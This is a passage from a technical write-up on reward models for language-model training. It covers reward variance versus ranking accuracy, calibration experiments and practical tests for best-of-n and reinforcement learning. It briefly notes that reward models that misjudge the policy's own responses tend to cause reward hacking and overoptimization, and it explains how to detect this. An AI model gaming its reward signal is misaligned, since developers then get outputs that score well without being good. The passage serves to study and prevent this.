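| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
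|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, mainly because the set included a perfectly accurate model designed to be bad for training.

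Accuracy still matters over a longer training run. With the imperfect models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. In the UltraFeedback column, the model that scored best of the five on other models' responses was the worst on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that such models are poor at training a policy and tend to cause reward hacking.

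Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for training one language model may not be the best for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several starting policies. This may be one reason why matching the reward model to the policy helped in the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues.

This complicates the case for calibration. The five imperfect models spread their scores more widely than the true reward did, despite ranking fewer pairs correctly, which roughly matches overconfidence. Yet at least one of them produced faster learning at first than the true reward did. Multiplying all the scores doesn't reproduce this advantage. It left the trends unchanged in preliminary tests, probably because it also multiplies the noise in each update. None of this applies to best-of-n, where a reward model with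 perfect ranking is always the best choice.

### Experiments that vary calibration or the labels

Few experiments seem to vary a reward model's calibration, or how finely its labels are graded, and then measure the trained policy. Thies and colleagues compare calibration with leaderboard scores, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* evaluates graded labels mainly by ranking accuracy.

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran the closest test of calibration. They read probabilities from two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One was their company's decision model, which has an output layer trained to choose among fixed answers, and the other used ordinary token probabilities. Both received the same correction, using 1,024 labelled answers. The researchers then used each judge to train a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. The algorithm subtracts the average score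 but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards still affected training.

On the policy's own answers, the decision model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, and the other judge had an ECE of 0.141. The policy solved 72.2% of test problems before training, 76.8% after training with the decision model, and 75.5% after training with the other judge. Training on random rewards gave 72.8%, and training on the real answer key gave 76.9%. The 1.3-point advantage of the better-calibrated judge has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each result after training comes from one run.

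Even a clear advantage would have been hard to interpret, because the decision model also ranked answers better (an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.943). In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, so the policy could learn little from either judge. When the experimenters trained only on hard problems, the decision model became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 when 17% were correct. The policy trained with it reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with the answer key, a difference that is again within the noise.

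A cleaner experiment would divide one reward model's scores by several temperatures and train a policy with each, keeping $\lambda$ fixed and leaving out per-prompt normalisation. The rankings would be identical, so any difference between the policies would come from the scale of the scores. Developers who have tried several values of $\lambda$ have in effect already run this experiment. The effect of miscalibration that varies between topics or styles remains untested, and no single $\lambda$ can offset it.

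There is even less evidence on label granularity. The DPO experiments with rating-based margins measured trained policies but did not use a separate reward model, so the case for finer labels is based almost entirely on ranking accuracy.

### A test for each use

A developer can predict how a reward model will perform in best-of-n without a calibration test. The developer should take about 500 prompts from real users and sample responses from the language model that will run in production. The reward model picks the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses to each prompt, and people or a checking program compare each pick with a randomly chosen response. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the win rate is no higher at 64 than at 16, the developer should limit n to 16.

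For reinforcement learning, the developer should first check how accurately the reward model ranks pairs of responses from the starting policy, because accuracy on other models' responses can mislead. The developer should also check how widely the scores spread within each prompt. Malik and colleagues advise using a top reward model's recipe to train a new one from the policy's own model lineage, instead of downloading the top model. If the algorithm doesn't normalise scores within prompts, fitting a temperature first makes values of $\lambda$ comparable between reward models.

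Next, the developer does short training runs with two or three values of $\lambda$ and at least two random seeds, including one run on random rewards. At several checkpoints, people compare the new responses with the starting policy's, and the developer checks the new responses' win rate against the reward model's prediction. In the example with doubled scores, the predicted win rate was 74% and the actual rate was 67%. A gap that widens from one checkpoint to the next is a sign of overoptimization, which the developer can address by stopping, raising $\lambda$ or refitting the reward model on new labels.

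A developer who filters pairs with a reward model picks the cut-off on one set of human labels and checks it on another, separately for each kind of prompt. If 300 pairs of one kind pass the filter and 90% of them are right, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The labels should come from an unfiltered sample that includes pairs whose responses are close in quality. Recording which kinds of prompt the filter removes is also useful, because a cut-off that keeps most mathematics pairs and few creative ones changes what the next model learns.

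The confidence cut-off for human review depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a review takes, and the developer should test reliability mainly on cases just above it. The developer should also measure how often reviewers agree with each other, because a review is less useful when reviewers often disagree. After launch, reviewers should see a small random sample of the verdicts the system accepted, along with the doubtful ones. Otherwise, every new label would come from a low-confidence case, and nobody would notice if the model began making errors with high confidence.
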